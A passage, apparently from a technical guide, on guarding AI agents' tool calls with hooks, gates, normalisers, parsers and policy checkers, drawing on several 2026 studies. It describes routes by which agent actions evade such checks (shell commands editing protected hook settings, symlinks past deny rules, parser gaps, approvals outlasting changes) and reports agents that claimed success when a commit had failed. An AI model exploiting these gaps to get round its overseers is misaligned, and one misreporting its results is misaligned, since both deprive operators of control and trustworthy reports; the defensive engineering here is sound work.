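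A hook on the file-editing tools likewise does not catch a shell command that rewrites a file. The `FileChanged` event can detect the change whatever caused it, but it runs too late to prevent the change. To protect a file from both kinds of edit, the administrator has to restrict writing at the operating-system level.

From version 2.1.314, a hook with a `Bash` matcher also covers shell commands that the model starts through the Monitor tool. In earlier versions, the same settings do not cover those commands.

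Extensions called *mods* run inside Claude Code's process and can call tools. According to Anthropic, since 9 November 2026 those calls don't trigger a permission prompt, even where the user's rules require one. Rules that deny a call and the organisation's policy still apply. In two of the more permissive modes, mods that the model writes turn on without the user's approval. A company that relied on a person to approve risky calls would therefore need to block outright any tool it can't trust mods to use.

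Users can switch off their own hooks and a project's hooks with the `disableAllHooks` setting, but not hooks that an administrator installs through the organisation's managed settings. The agent is also a risk because it might edit the hook settings, and Claude Code normally picks up such changes while running. Its file-editing tools require permission before changing a settings file, but a shell command might reach the same file. The administrator should keep the hook's script and settings where the agent's account has no write access.

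Anthropic recommends permission rules over hooks for firmly allowing or denying a call, partly because the optional filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook is only best effort. Hooks are still useful for conditions that a fixed permission rule cannot express, such as one based on the shop's running total.

### One gate for several frameworks

A company may have agents built on several frameworks, each with its own hooks. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a single gate for 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. A small library modifies the code that receives the model's responses. When a response contains a tool call, the library holds the call and sends its name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway.

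The gateway processes the call in three stages:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If the arguments go deeper, it flags the call as suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by burying text below the limit.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for seven kinds of danger, such as database injection and access to password files.
3. It checks the arguments against the company's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

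The library pauses the agent until the decision arrives. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model often takes a second or more to write its next response, so this delay is hardly a reason to leave out a gate.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in the main test. It also blocked six of 500 ordinary calls (1.2%), all legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition. The detection result is weaker evidence than the timing because Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from documented techniques in the categories their patterns cover. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants.

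The patterns would also pass an oversized refund, because `amount_cents: 7000` contains nothing suspicious. A policy could cap each refund, but the shop would still need code to track the day's total.

AEGIS does not cover calls made outside the modified client. If the shop's agent used `run_command` to start a script, the gateway would check the text of the command but not the requests the script then sent to the payment provider.

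*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the gate into the host. Calls to the host's own tools, calls to tools on MCP servers, and calls by sub-agents (agents that the main agent starts for part of a task) all go through the same decision function. This closes a common gap, in which a developer guards the built-in tools and later connects a server whose tools bypass the guard.

Agentao denies malformed calls and calls to unknown tools. Outside read-only mode, its published procedure, like AgentSpec, allows a call to a known tool if no rule matches the call and the tool's entry does not require confirmation. Jin and colleagues also have to trust the host and its enforcement code, so an attacker who can change either one controls the gate.

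### What a tool's name leaves out

A gate in the host checks a call using the tool's name and description and the call's arguments. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this is not enough. The description of a tool called `write_file` says that it writes content to a file, but its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service.

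Adam and colleagues added a hidden message to a real tool server to imitate a recent data leak. Neither the tool's name nor its arguments reveal that it contacts the network, so a gate that saw only the call would treat the call as a local edit and might allow it in a session where the user had forbidden all network traffic.

Their solution combines analysis of the tool's code with limits inside the tool:

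1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program reads its source code and lists the effects it could have. For `write_file`, the list contains writing files and sending data over the network.
2. The analysis cannot tell which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small check that accepts limits for that call, such as a single permitted folder.
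3. A second analysis confirms that the developer wrapped every operation and that the code cannot change the limits.
4. When the model makes a call, the host compares the tool's possible effects with the user's policy. It then rejects the call or sends it with the limits attached.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the agent saved a key to a file and edited the user's shell configuration, and in the harmful version it guessed the wrong folder for the key. Another scenario used the tool with the hidden message. In the third, the agent published a project on GitHub, and the harmful version included a secret key. They recorded the sessions and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

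| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with limits for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox let the hidden message and the secret key out but blocked the edit the user wanted. Code analysis alone also blocked that session because it could not verify that the files were the right ones.

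The test was small, with only six replayed sessions, and the prototype received a suitable policy for each one. It therefore shows that the mechanism can enforce a good policy, but not where such policies would come from. The prototype also handles only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false blocks. The analysis cannot follow a tool into shell commands, databases or web services. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the host also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code.

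### Finding unguarded routes

The same effect can have several routes, so a search for gaps should start from the effect:

1. **Name the effect.** For the shop, it is "money leaves the shop's account", whichever tool sends it.
2. **List every route to it.** Find each credential that the payment provider accepts, and each program or person that can use it. Include shells, sub-agents, extensions, commands that users type and scheduled scripts.
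3. **Try each route safely.** Send a one-cent refund in the provider's test system and look for a matching decision in the gate's log.
4. **Break the gate on purpose.** Rename its script, then make it hang, and confirm that the test refund stops both times.
5. **Compare the records.** Jin and colleagues require a logged decision before every call that runs. If the provider's records show a payment with no earlier decision in the log, the money took a route that the gate does not cover.
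6. **Close the route.** Remove the credential, or put the limit where the routes meet, such as a daily cap on the key at the payment provider.
7. **Repeat the search** whenever someone adds a tool, issues a credential or updates the host.

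## Normalising arguments before they are checked

A gate can approve the wrong action even when every call passes through it. The gate receives text, and different texts can refer to the same file, web address, sum or command:

| What the call refers to | Some ways to write it |
|---|---|
| A file | `exports/july.csv`, `./exports//july.csv`, or the name of a link that leads to it |
| A web address | `https://shop.example/returns`, `HTTPS://Shop.Example:443/returns` |
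| A sum in cents | `7000`, `7000.0`, `7e3` |
| A command | `ls -al`, `ls -a -l`, `ls "-al"` |

A rule that compares text treats these spellings as different things. Suppose a customer paid $120 for order `A-1042`, and the shop's order database ignores capitalisation but its refund log does not. The agent refunds $70 on `A-1042`, and the next day it asks to refund $70 on `a-1042`. The gate finds the order but no earlier refund under that spelling, so it approves the second refund, and the customer receives $140 back on a $120 order.

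The opposite problem is that the same text can refer to different things, depending on which program reads it and when. The gate then approves one action and the tool carries out another.

### Two conditions for a normaliser

A normaliser is a function N that converts an argument x to a standard, or *canonical*, form. It should meet two conditions:

> N(N(x)) = N(x)
>
> Running N(x) has the same effect as running x.

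The first condition is that normalising a value again changes nothing. This matters because the host, a proxy and the tool may each normalise the same value. In web addresses, for example, `%41` stands for the letter A and `%25` for the percent sign. A function that decodes every such code turns `%2541` into `%41`, and a second pass turns that into `A`. If the gate decodes once and the tool decodes again, the tool opens a different address from the one the gate checked. A safer normaliser decodes only the codes for letters, digits and a few harmless marks, so it leaves `%2541` unchanged however often it runs.

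The second condition rules out conversions that change what the call does. Converting to lower case is safe for the site's name in a web address, but not for a file name on most Linux systems, where `Report.csv` and `report.csv` are different files. A host may change a call's effect on purpose, as clamping does, but it should do so openly and not inside a normaliser.

Meeting both conditions makes a normaliser safe but not necessarily useful, because a function that returns every argument unchanged meets them too. To be useful, N must also give the same result for different spellings of the same thing. This is feasible for order numbers and sums but impossible in general for shell commands, because no program can decide for every pair of commands whether they do the same thing.

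Once the host has computed N(x), it should give that value to both the gate and the tool. If the gate checks N(x) but the tool receives x, any error in N can let the tool run on arguments the gate would have rejected.

### A sum of money

The schema for `issue_refund` asks for a whole number of cents. A normaliser for that argument can be very short:

```python
def normalise_cents(value):
    if type(value) is int:
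        return value
    if type(value) is float and value.is_integer():
        return int(value)
    raise Refused("amount_cents must be a whole number of cents")
```

The call is written in JSON, where `7000`, `7000.0` and `7e3` are the same number. The function converts all three to the integer 7000, and running it again leaves 7000 unchanged. It rejects the text `"70.00"`, which could mean $70 or 70 cents, because a guess would determine how much the customer is paid.

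A tool that takes an amount in dollars can introduce an error when converting it to cents. Most programming languages store 19.99 as a binary fraction slightly below its true value, so multiplying it by 100 and dropping the fraction gives 1998 cents. The shop can avoid this by taking the amount as text and converting it with decimal arithmetic. But text can be ambiguous, since `1.500` means one and a half in the United States and fifteen hundred in Germany, so the normaliser should accept one format and reject the rest. It also needs the order's currency from the shop's records, because some currencies, such as the yen, have no cents in use.

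### A file path

Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent that may read only files inside the folder `/repo`. The agent requests `exports/latest`, which is inside the folder but is a *symbolic link*, an entry that redirects to another location, in this case `/private/payroll`. If only the name is checked, the request passes and the tool opens the payroll.

The repair is to find the real location first and check that:

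```python
root = Path("/repo").resolve()
path = (root / requested).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(root):
    raise Refused("outside the permitted folder")
```

`resolve` follows every link and works out every `..` (the folder above). The result contains no links, so resolving it again changes nothing. It refers to the same file as the original name, provided nobody changes a link in between.

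Two details can break the second condition. First, some code removes `..` from the text of the path before following links, which can lead to the wrong folder because the folder above a link is usually not the folder above the link's target. Second, the right way to resolve a path depends on what the tool does with it. Reading a link reads its target, but deleting a link removes only the link. If a deletion tool resolved the whole path, a request to remove a link would delete the target instead. Such a tool should resolve only the folder and leave the last name in the path as it is.

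The last check in the code compares folders because comparing only characters would treat `/repo-old` as part of `/repo`. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes this mistake in the reference file server for MCP, which could give access to unintended files if their path began with the name of a permitted folder. Its developers fixed this in version 2025.7.01. OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025) reports the same flaw in Claude Code's check on its working folder.

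Rules that forbid a file need the same care as rules that permit a folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that Claude Code did not strictly enforce a user's deny rules when it reached a file through a symbolic link. The path in the call was the link's, so it did not match the file path in the rule. Anthropic has fixed this too.

The command that deleted Grigorev's database posed the same problem. It did not name what it would delete, so a check on the command would not have found the database. Terraform can save a list of planned changes and carry out that list later, so a gate could check the list for the production database first.

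### When the checker and the program parse differently

To check a call, the gate has to *parse* it, which means working out its structure from the text. If the tool then parses the same text again, it can get different values. For example, if a JSON object contains `amount_cents` twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so the gate might check a refund of $1 while the payment code sends $100. The host can prevent this by rejecting repeated fields, parsing the call once, and passing the parsed values to both the gate and the tool.

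Shell commands are harder to normalise because the shell's grammar is large and full of special cases. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents. Each checker parses a command to decide whether to allow it, and then the agent gives the original text to a shell, which parses it again. Li ran the same commands through each unmodified checker and through Bash in an isolated container, then compared the checker's decisions with what the commands did. All eight checkers allowed some commands that broke a read-only policy.

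The repair is to parse the command once and then run the result without a shell. An operating system can start a program directly from a list of arguments:

```text
Shell string     grep -n "late refund" notes.txt
Argument list    ["grep", "-n", "late refund", "notes.txt"]
```

A shell needs the quotation marks to recognise `late refund` as one argument. In the argument list it is already one item, and the operating system treats quotes, dollar signs and semicolons inside an item as ordinary characters.

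Li's system, ShellPlan, builds such lists from the commands that agents already write:

1. It parses the command into a plan, accepting only a strict subset of Bash. It refers anything outside the subset to a person.
2. It checks each program in the plan and the program's arguments against a list of permitted forms.
3. It fills in variables and file patterns, and checks the arguments again.
4. It starts the programs directly from the approved plan.

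Arguments need to be checked because a program interprets them after the shell has finished. An early version of ShellPlan without this check allowed 32 of 55 test commands that would make an ordinary inspection program write a file or start another program.

In a test with ten models, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded without a gate and none succeeded with ShellPlan. Completed ordinary tasks fell from 93 to 74 out of 100 with ShellPlan. Most of the loss came from four smaller models, which completed 18 of 40 tasks instead of 33, while six frontier models completed 56 of 60 instead of all 60. The test put ShellPlan at a disadvantage because four of every ten ordinary tasks deliberately asked for shell features it does not support, and nobody was available to approve the commands it referred.

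Results on existing commands varied more. ShellPlan referred 12 of 161 read-only commands in one collection. In one set of recordings of real agents, it accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another, it accepted none of 108, because every command began by changing folder. A company that wants to run agents this way should first test the parser on its own logs.

ShellPlan also has to meet the second condition for a normaliser, since its plan replaces the original command. Of 434 commands it accepted from a public collection, 407 gave the same result as in Bash. Most of the other 27 differed for reasons such as time limits or output that varies from run to run. One harmless command printed the wrong text because ShellPlan connected its input differently, so a plan can be safe and still not do quite the same thing as the model's command.

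Claude Code's hooks offer the same choice between a list and a string. Anthropic explains that if a hook's settings include `args`, Claude Code starts the program directly and passes each item exactly as written. Without `args`, a shell parses the whole command. The budget hook shown earlier includes `"args": []`, so Claude Code starts its program directly.

Some text will always be impossible to parse reliably, and the safe response is to refuse it or send it for review. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that evaluates actions in a fixed format containing the operation, its arguments and the real location of each target. A separate component translates shell commands into this format and marks a command as undecidable if it cannot list everything the command would do. Claude Code's optional filter on hooks also errs towards checking, by running the hook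 when it cannot identify the commands in a piece of shell text.

Jing tested the translation with pairs of cases. Different ways of writing the same effect had to receive the same decision, and similar text with different effects had to receive different decisions. These tests exposed a flaw that 313 older test cases had missed. Two parts of the system followed different rules about quotation marks, so neither handled a semicolon inside quotes properly. When 65 test commands ran without the gate, 25 had effects outside the permitted area. With the gate, none did, and no harmless command was blocked. The gate cannot detect effects outside the file system, such as a payment.

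### When a name changes its meaning after the check

A check can be correct when the gate makes it and wrong by the time the tool acts. Someone may redirect a link, edit a script or spend the rest of a budget in between. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

Agents leave long gaps between tool calls because the model has to write each call before it can run. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it had not changed. Combining two such calls into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but another program can still make a change in that time.

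The check and the action must form a single uninterruptible step to close the gap completely. For example, say the shop's agent has spent $60 of its $100 daily budget when two conversations each request a $30 refund at the same moment. Both checks read $60 as the amount spent, both pass, and the day's total reaches $120. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the same example with a team's spending credits, where each check is correct for the balance it reads.

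The shop can prevent this by reserving the money in the same database operation that checks the limit:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET spent_cents = spent_cents + 3000
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND spent_cents + 3000 <= 10000;
```

The database handles the two requests one after the other. The first changes the row, and its refund goes ahead. The second would push the total over the limit, so it changes nothing and the gate refuses the call. If the payment provider then rejects the first refund, the shop has to release the reservation.

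Human approval lengthens the gap. A supervisor might approve a refund an hour after the agent asked for it, by which time other refunds have used up the budget. Unless the shop reserved the money at the start, the gate has to check the total again after the approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code that let an action go beyond what someone had approved. In five, the approval still applied after something had changed, such as a script being rewritten or a link redirected. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what ran. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments. Rechecking just before the action ran would not help in such a case unless the approval also recorded the exact action.

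Santos-Grueiro's repair does both. An approval specifies the target, the operation and a digital fingerprint of the content. The service that makes the change checks that the approval is still valid, that the facts behind it still hold, and that the request matches it, all in the same step as the change. If a different service manages approvals, that service issues an expiring, single-use reservation for that exact action.

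In tests with LangChain, a library for building agents, this check stopped 28 unauthorised writes that went through when LangChain ran without it. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so it could not have detected the problem. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. It covers only changes that go through the service, and it depends on a policy that lists every relevant fact.

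For files, the equivalent is to check the opened file rather than its name. When ShellPlan writes to a file, it follows the path one folder at a time, refuses any link, opens the file and checks it again before changing its contents. Li ran 1,000 rounds in which another program kept replacing a folder with a link to somewhere outside the workspace. No write landed outside, but 741 rounds ended in an unhandled error, which is a clumsy way to fail closed.

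### When the host itself changes the call

A call can also change between the gate and the program without any attacker. The host may wrap a command in its own text and pass it to a shell, which passes arguments to a program, which parses them again. Each step can drop a quotation mark or cut a long line. When this happens, the delivery path behaves like a normaliser that breaks the second condition.

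Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens in real work. Their main sample contains 47,828 shell calls on Windows, which six developers at one company made through Claude Code and Codex in 261 sessions. Rerunning the commands could do damage, so they kept the host's way of starting each one but replaced the program that would have carried it out with one that only reported the text it received.

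Yang and colleagues used the receiving program's own parser to compare the structure of the commands in that text and the model's, and recorded the first step at which it differed. They did not compare the texts letter by letter because different texts can mean the same command. String comparison wrongly counted 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

The study concentrated on *exposed* calls, which contain code, escape sequences or long text. Of 7,491 exposed calls through Claude Code's Bash tool, 902 (12.0%) changed in transit. One common change merged pairs of backslashes into single ones. Of the 663 calls that ran with this change, 535 (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error.

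Linux results were better when the host passed the command to Bash as a single argument. None of more than 160,000 such calls changed. Hosts that typed the command into an interactive shell, or edited it first, altered some commands. The problem also occurs outside shells. An MCP server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

These changes are easy to mistake for the model's errors. Yang and colleagues examined 102 failed calls from the production sessions for which they had reference labels, based mainly on agreement between two people. The delivery path had caused 56 of the failures, but an AI judge that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to the model. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model. A stronger judge would face the same difficulty because a transcript contains the model's text and the resulting error, but not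 the text that the shell received.

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by running the same model-written commands with and without one extra parsing step. The extra step lowered success by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight model configurations. When the prompt described the extra step, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote commands that recovered nearly all the loss, but two other configurations recovered none of it. The effect disappeared entirely when the host escaped the command correctly or when the command was put in a temporary script.

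The agent in a real session usually gets no such description. In one test, Yang and colleagues had 13 models make a git commit with a message that contained quotation marks, using a Windows setup that altered the command. All the models wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway.

Their repair, INTACT, delivers the command unaltered or refuses it:

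1. Its developers measure each way of starting a command once, to find the steps that change text.
2. For each call, INTACT sends the command by a route that those steps do not parse, such as a file that the shell reads or an encoded argument.
3. If no such route exists, it refuses the call and tells the model what did not run and why.

Adding more quotation marks is not enough, because the next parser may treat them differently. When Yang and colleagues introduced 30 faults at known steps, requoting every argument repaired only three. INTACT repaired 17 and refused the other 13, which arose inside the final program.

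They also replayed failed benchmark tasks, keeping the agent's recorded actions and repairing only the delivery path. Of 173 failures that involved a changed call, 137 (79.2%) succeeded on replay. None of the 187 failures without a changed call did, which is good evidence that the repair affects only delivery. Most of the remaining 36 failed at an action that the path had not altered, or because the agent had given up after a misleading error. In the production sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. Of these 3,577 calls, 3,540 ran, all unchanged. The median delay was 4 milliseconds.

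When INTACT puts a command in a file, the shell receives only an instruction to run that file. A gate that checked this instruction would miss the command inside. Yang and colleagues therefore apply Claude Code's permission rules to the original command, and INTACT changes only how the host delivers it.

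## Validating arguments against types, limits and facts

Once a call is in standard form, the gate can test whether it breaks a rule. Some checks need only the call itself, while others need the shop's database, a log of earlier calls or a person's approval. The table shows four levels of checks on the refund, starting with the one that needs the least information.

| Level | Check on the refund | An error it catches | An error it misses |
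|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and type | `order_id` is text and `amount_cents` is a whole number | The word `"seventy"` as the amount | 70 cents instead of $70 |
| Range and units | The amount is between 1 and 10000 cents | $7,000 instead of $70 | $70 on the wrong order |
| Facts in the records | The order exists and the shop owes exactly this amount on it | 70 cents instead of $70, or any refund where the shop owes nothing | A refund the shop owes but has no budget for today |
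| History and consent | The agent looked up the order, the day's total stays within $100, and a supervisor approved any refund above $50 | The $70 refund, which would bring the total to $130 | A refund for damage that the customer invented |

The customer's $70 refund passes the first three levels and fails the fourth. It makes sense to run the levels in this order, because a database query needs a well-formed order number and a supervisor shouldn't have to review a refund that the records already rule out.

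### Shape and type

The host can check a call's shape and type after the model writes it. Many vendors also offer *constrained generation*, which prevents the model from producing text that breaks the schema. OpenAI announced its version in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024). OpenAI's older JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee any particular fields.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as part of a word or a few digits. At each step the model gives every token t a probability p(t), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. For constrained generation, the vendor compiles the schema into a grammar. At each step the grammar determines the set V of tokens that can still lead to a valid call. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales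 up the rest:

> q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V, if t is in V
>
> q(t) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written `"amount_cents":` and gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to `7` and 0.1 to `1`. The schema requires a whole number, so the quotation mark is not in V and the model can't write the amount as a word. The probability of `7` becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and that of `1` becomes 0.25. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers. With the constraint, the tool receives `2`, where the model might otherwise have written `"two"` or `"2"`.

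The constraint doesn't make the number correct, and it can hide a mistake. A model that was about to write the text `"70.00"` must write a whole number instead, and may write 70. The shop's normaliser would have rejected the ambiguous text, but it accepts 70, and the customer gets 70 cents.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also warns that the model may invent values when its input has nothing to do with the schema. If a customer never gave an order number, a model that has begun a refund call still has to put something in `order_id`. OpenAI's schemas must list every field as required, but a field may accept `null`. The shop could allow `null` in `order_id` and have the gate refuse any call where it appears, so that the agent can leave the number out instead of inventing one.

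### Limits that vendors do not enforce

Vendors support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for these schemas, and often leave out limits on numbers. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` and limits on text length as unsupported, both in tool arguments and in structured replies. A request containing any of them gets an error. AWS lists the same gaps for Bedrock, its service for running models. According to Databricks' *Structured outputs*, its model services do not enforce limits on length or size, including `maxLength`. Developers who use such limits should test whether the service rejects the schema or ignores the limit.

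OpenAI supports numeric ranges, text patterns and array sizes, but not for fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data. A shop that fine-tuned its support agent would have to take the refund limit out of the schema. OpenAI also rejects requests for strict function calls that use unsupported parts of JSON Schema.

Anthropic's programming libraries can make an unenforced limit harder to notice. For structured replies, most of their helpers delete an unsupported limit from the schema and add it to the field's description, where it is only an instruction to the model. Only some helpers then check the reply against the original limit. In TypeScript, for example, the helper for schemas written with the Zod library does, but the helper for plain JSON schemas does not. A developer who writes `maximum: 10000` and sees no error could easily assume that the library enforces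 it.

A list of permitted values can replace a short range. Anthropic's flight-search example allows one to ten passengers by listing the ten numbers. A $100 refund limit, counted in cents, would need 10,000 values, but OpenAI allows only 1,000 in a whole schema. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of text values. If the schema contains `Gift card`, the model may return `Gift Card`, so the host has to normalise the value before comparing it. Output may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches the length limit, so the host should check why the model stopped before parsing the output.

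The gate should check the refund amount in its own code, even if the vendor supports ranges in schemas. Every refund reduces the remaining budget, so a limit written into the schema is out of date as soon as another conversation issues a refund.

Units are harder to check than ranges because a value in the wrong unit can still be a plausible refund. For example, an agent might enter 70 instead of 7000 for a $70 refund when the tool expects cents. A $1 minimum would stop this mistake, but it would also block a genuine 50-cent refund. Naming the parameter `amount_cents` makes the mistake less likely, but to catch it reliably, the gate has to compare the amount with what the shop owes.

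### Facts in the records

Records checks protect the shop, but they could also hinder the agent. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether a few of them could raise the number of tasks an agent completes. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures without these checks, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error, so the agent had no sign that anything needed correcting.

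Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks by hand. Each reads the proposed call and the current database, and either lets the call through or returns a reason for refusing it:

- **Cancellation:** the fare, booking time, insurance and flights already taken must make the reservation eligible.
- **Baggage:** a change must charge correctly for bags and must not remove any against the policy.
- **Passengers:** the number of passengers on a booking cannot change.
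- **Reading first:** the agent must have read a record before changing it.

The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted 50 tasks five times each. With the checks, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something. On the other 24 tasks, the difference could have been chance.

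Blocking calls raised the success rate because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking fails the task, but one whose call is blocked can still complete it correctly. In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents on gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation check used the date in the database rather than the customer's account.

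GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This is weaker evidence because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test, and the range of error around the improvement extends almost to zero. The model still attempted forbidden changes, and the checks blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs.

The checks themselves were of very uneven quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as wrong if the solution makes the same change:

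| Check | Calls blocked | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Reading first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was wrong 95% of the time. In a trial with these four checks and a fifth, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate, while removing any other single check raised it. A passenger-count check never blocked a legitimate call but did not help the agent finish more tasks. An airline might want that check anyway.

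Some blocks left the agent stuck. In one task, it repeatedly hit the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The checks also fail open, which suits an experiment on task success but would be a poor choice for handling refunds.

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Adding a set of checks changed successes from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance, and a bug in the checks explained most of the drop. If a shop's refund function already compares the amount with the order, repeating the comparison adds little.

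Two features of the study's design may have made the checks look more effective than they are. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline's policy but tested them on one fixed set of tasks, so new tasks could expose more errors like the one in the baggage check. Each refusal also gave a reason, and some of the gain may have come from that hint.

### History and consent in LeanGuard

The database can show that the shop owes $70. It may not record whether the agent looked up the order in this conversation, or whether the supervisor's approval was for this refund or an earlier one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks these conditions as well as types and records. Its rules are in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs.

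For each call, LeanGuard works as follows:

1. The host intercepts the call and treats everything in it as untrusted.
2. An *adapter*, which is code written for the company's own systems, takes a snapshot of the records and works out the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. The gate evaluates the rules using the call, those facts and its own log of earlier events.
4. If the rules allow the call, the gate logs a reservation, and only then does the host run the tool.
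5. The gate logs whether the tool succeeded, failed or left the outcome unknown.

If the payment provider sends the $70 but its confirmation never arrives, a retry could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, LeanGuard treats a single-use action as used as soon as the reservation is made, and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown.

Only the adapter and the log supply evidence, so the words "the supervisor has approved this refund" in a delivery note do not count as approval. To obtain approval, the host prepares a proposal that contains the exact action, its arguments, the state of the records and the details to show the person. The approval allows that proposal to be carried out once. An agent with approval to refund $70 on order `A-1042` cannot use it to refund $90, or to send $70 a second time.

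For history, the rule language has three operators. In the shop, they could express conditions like these:

```text
ONCE      the agent looked up this order at some earlier point
PREVIOUS  the last logged event on this order was a look-up
SINCE     the order has stayed unchanged since the agent looked it up
```

A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order.

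The gate combines its rules in the way described earlier, with permits, requirements and prohibitions, and adds one more condition. Let c stand for the call together with the facts and the history, and let p, r and f be the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply. Then:

> allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c) ∧ ¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬fₙ(c) ∧ errorfree(c)

The last term means that the gate evaluated every relevant rule without an error. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false", so if the shop's database is down, the gate denies the refund whether the shop wrote the budget rule as a requirement or as a prohibition.

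### What the proofs guarantee

Sankar and colleagues defined mathematically what each rule means, separately from the program that evaluates the rules. They then proved that the program returns "allow" exactly when the call meets that definition, for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proofs when the company builds the policy, so the gate doesn't need to prove anything while handling a customer's request.

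This rules out a class of bugs in the evaluator, such as an operator that checks the wrong event when two calls arrive close together. It doesn't show whether the rules themselves are right. If someone at the shop enters the daily limit as 100000 cents instead of 10000, every proof still holds, and the gate will let the agent refund $1,000 a day.

The guarantee also depends on the adapter reporting the records correctly and on every consequential call passing through the gate. It does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent wrongly, in one case omitting the payment limit that the customer had set. A shop can avoid that step by putting a confirmation button in its own interface instead of having a model interpret the customer's reply.

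### LeanGuard's results

The first test used 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench and five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. A model drafted the three policies from the benchmark's written policies, and Sankar and colleagues corrected the drafts by hand. The final policies had 45 rules in 583 lines.

Without a gate, the agents carried out at least 33 record-changing calls that the rules forbid. The true number is probably higher, because nobody could check afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran, as expected from a design in which the host runs only what the gate allows. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with it when each refusal included the broken rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell more in retail, from 73.9% to 66.0%, and rose slightly in airline and telecom.

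To measure violations without relying on LeanGuard's own rules, Sankar and colleagues had the largest Qwen model judge whether each conversation broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining cases came from gaps in the rules, and others were errors by the judge, which had no access to the records the gate had used.

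Over two versions of the test, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which only 17 had arguments that failed the tool's schema. It stopped 534 calls for tools outside the agent's policy (mostly tools that operate the customer's own phone), 572 that lacked the necessary authority or consent, and 411 that broke a rule about the order or repetition of calls. A call can count in more than one of these categories. Even very small models can now write a well-formed call, so most of the useful checking depends on records, history and consent.

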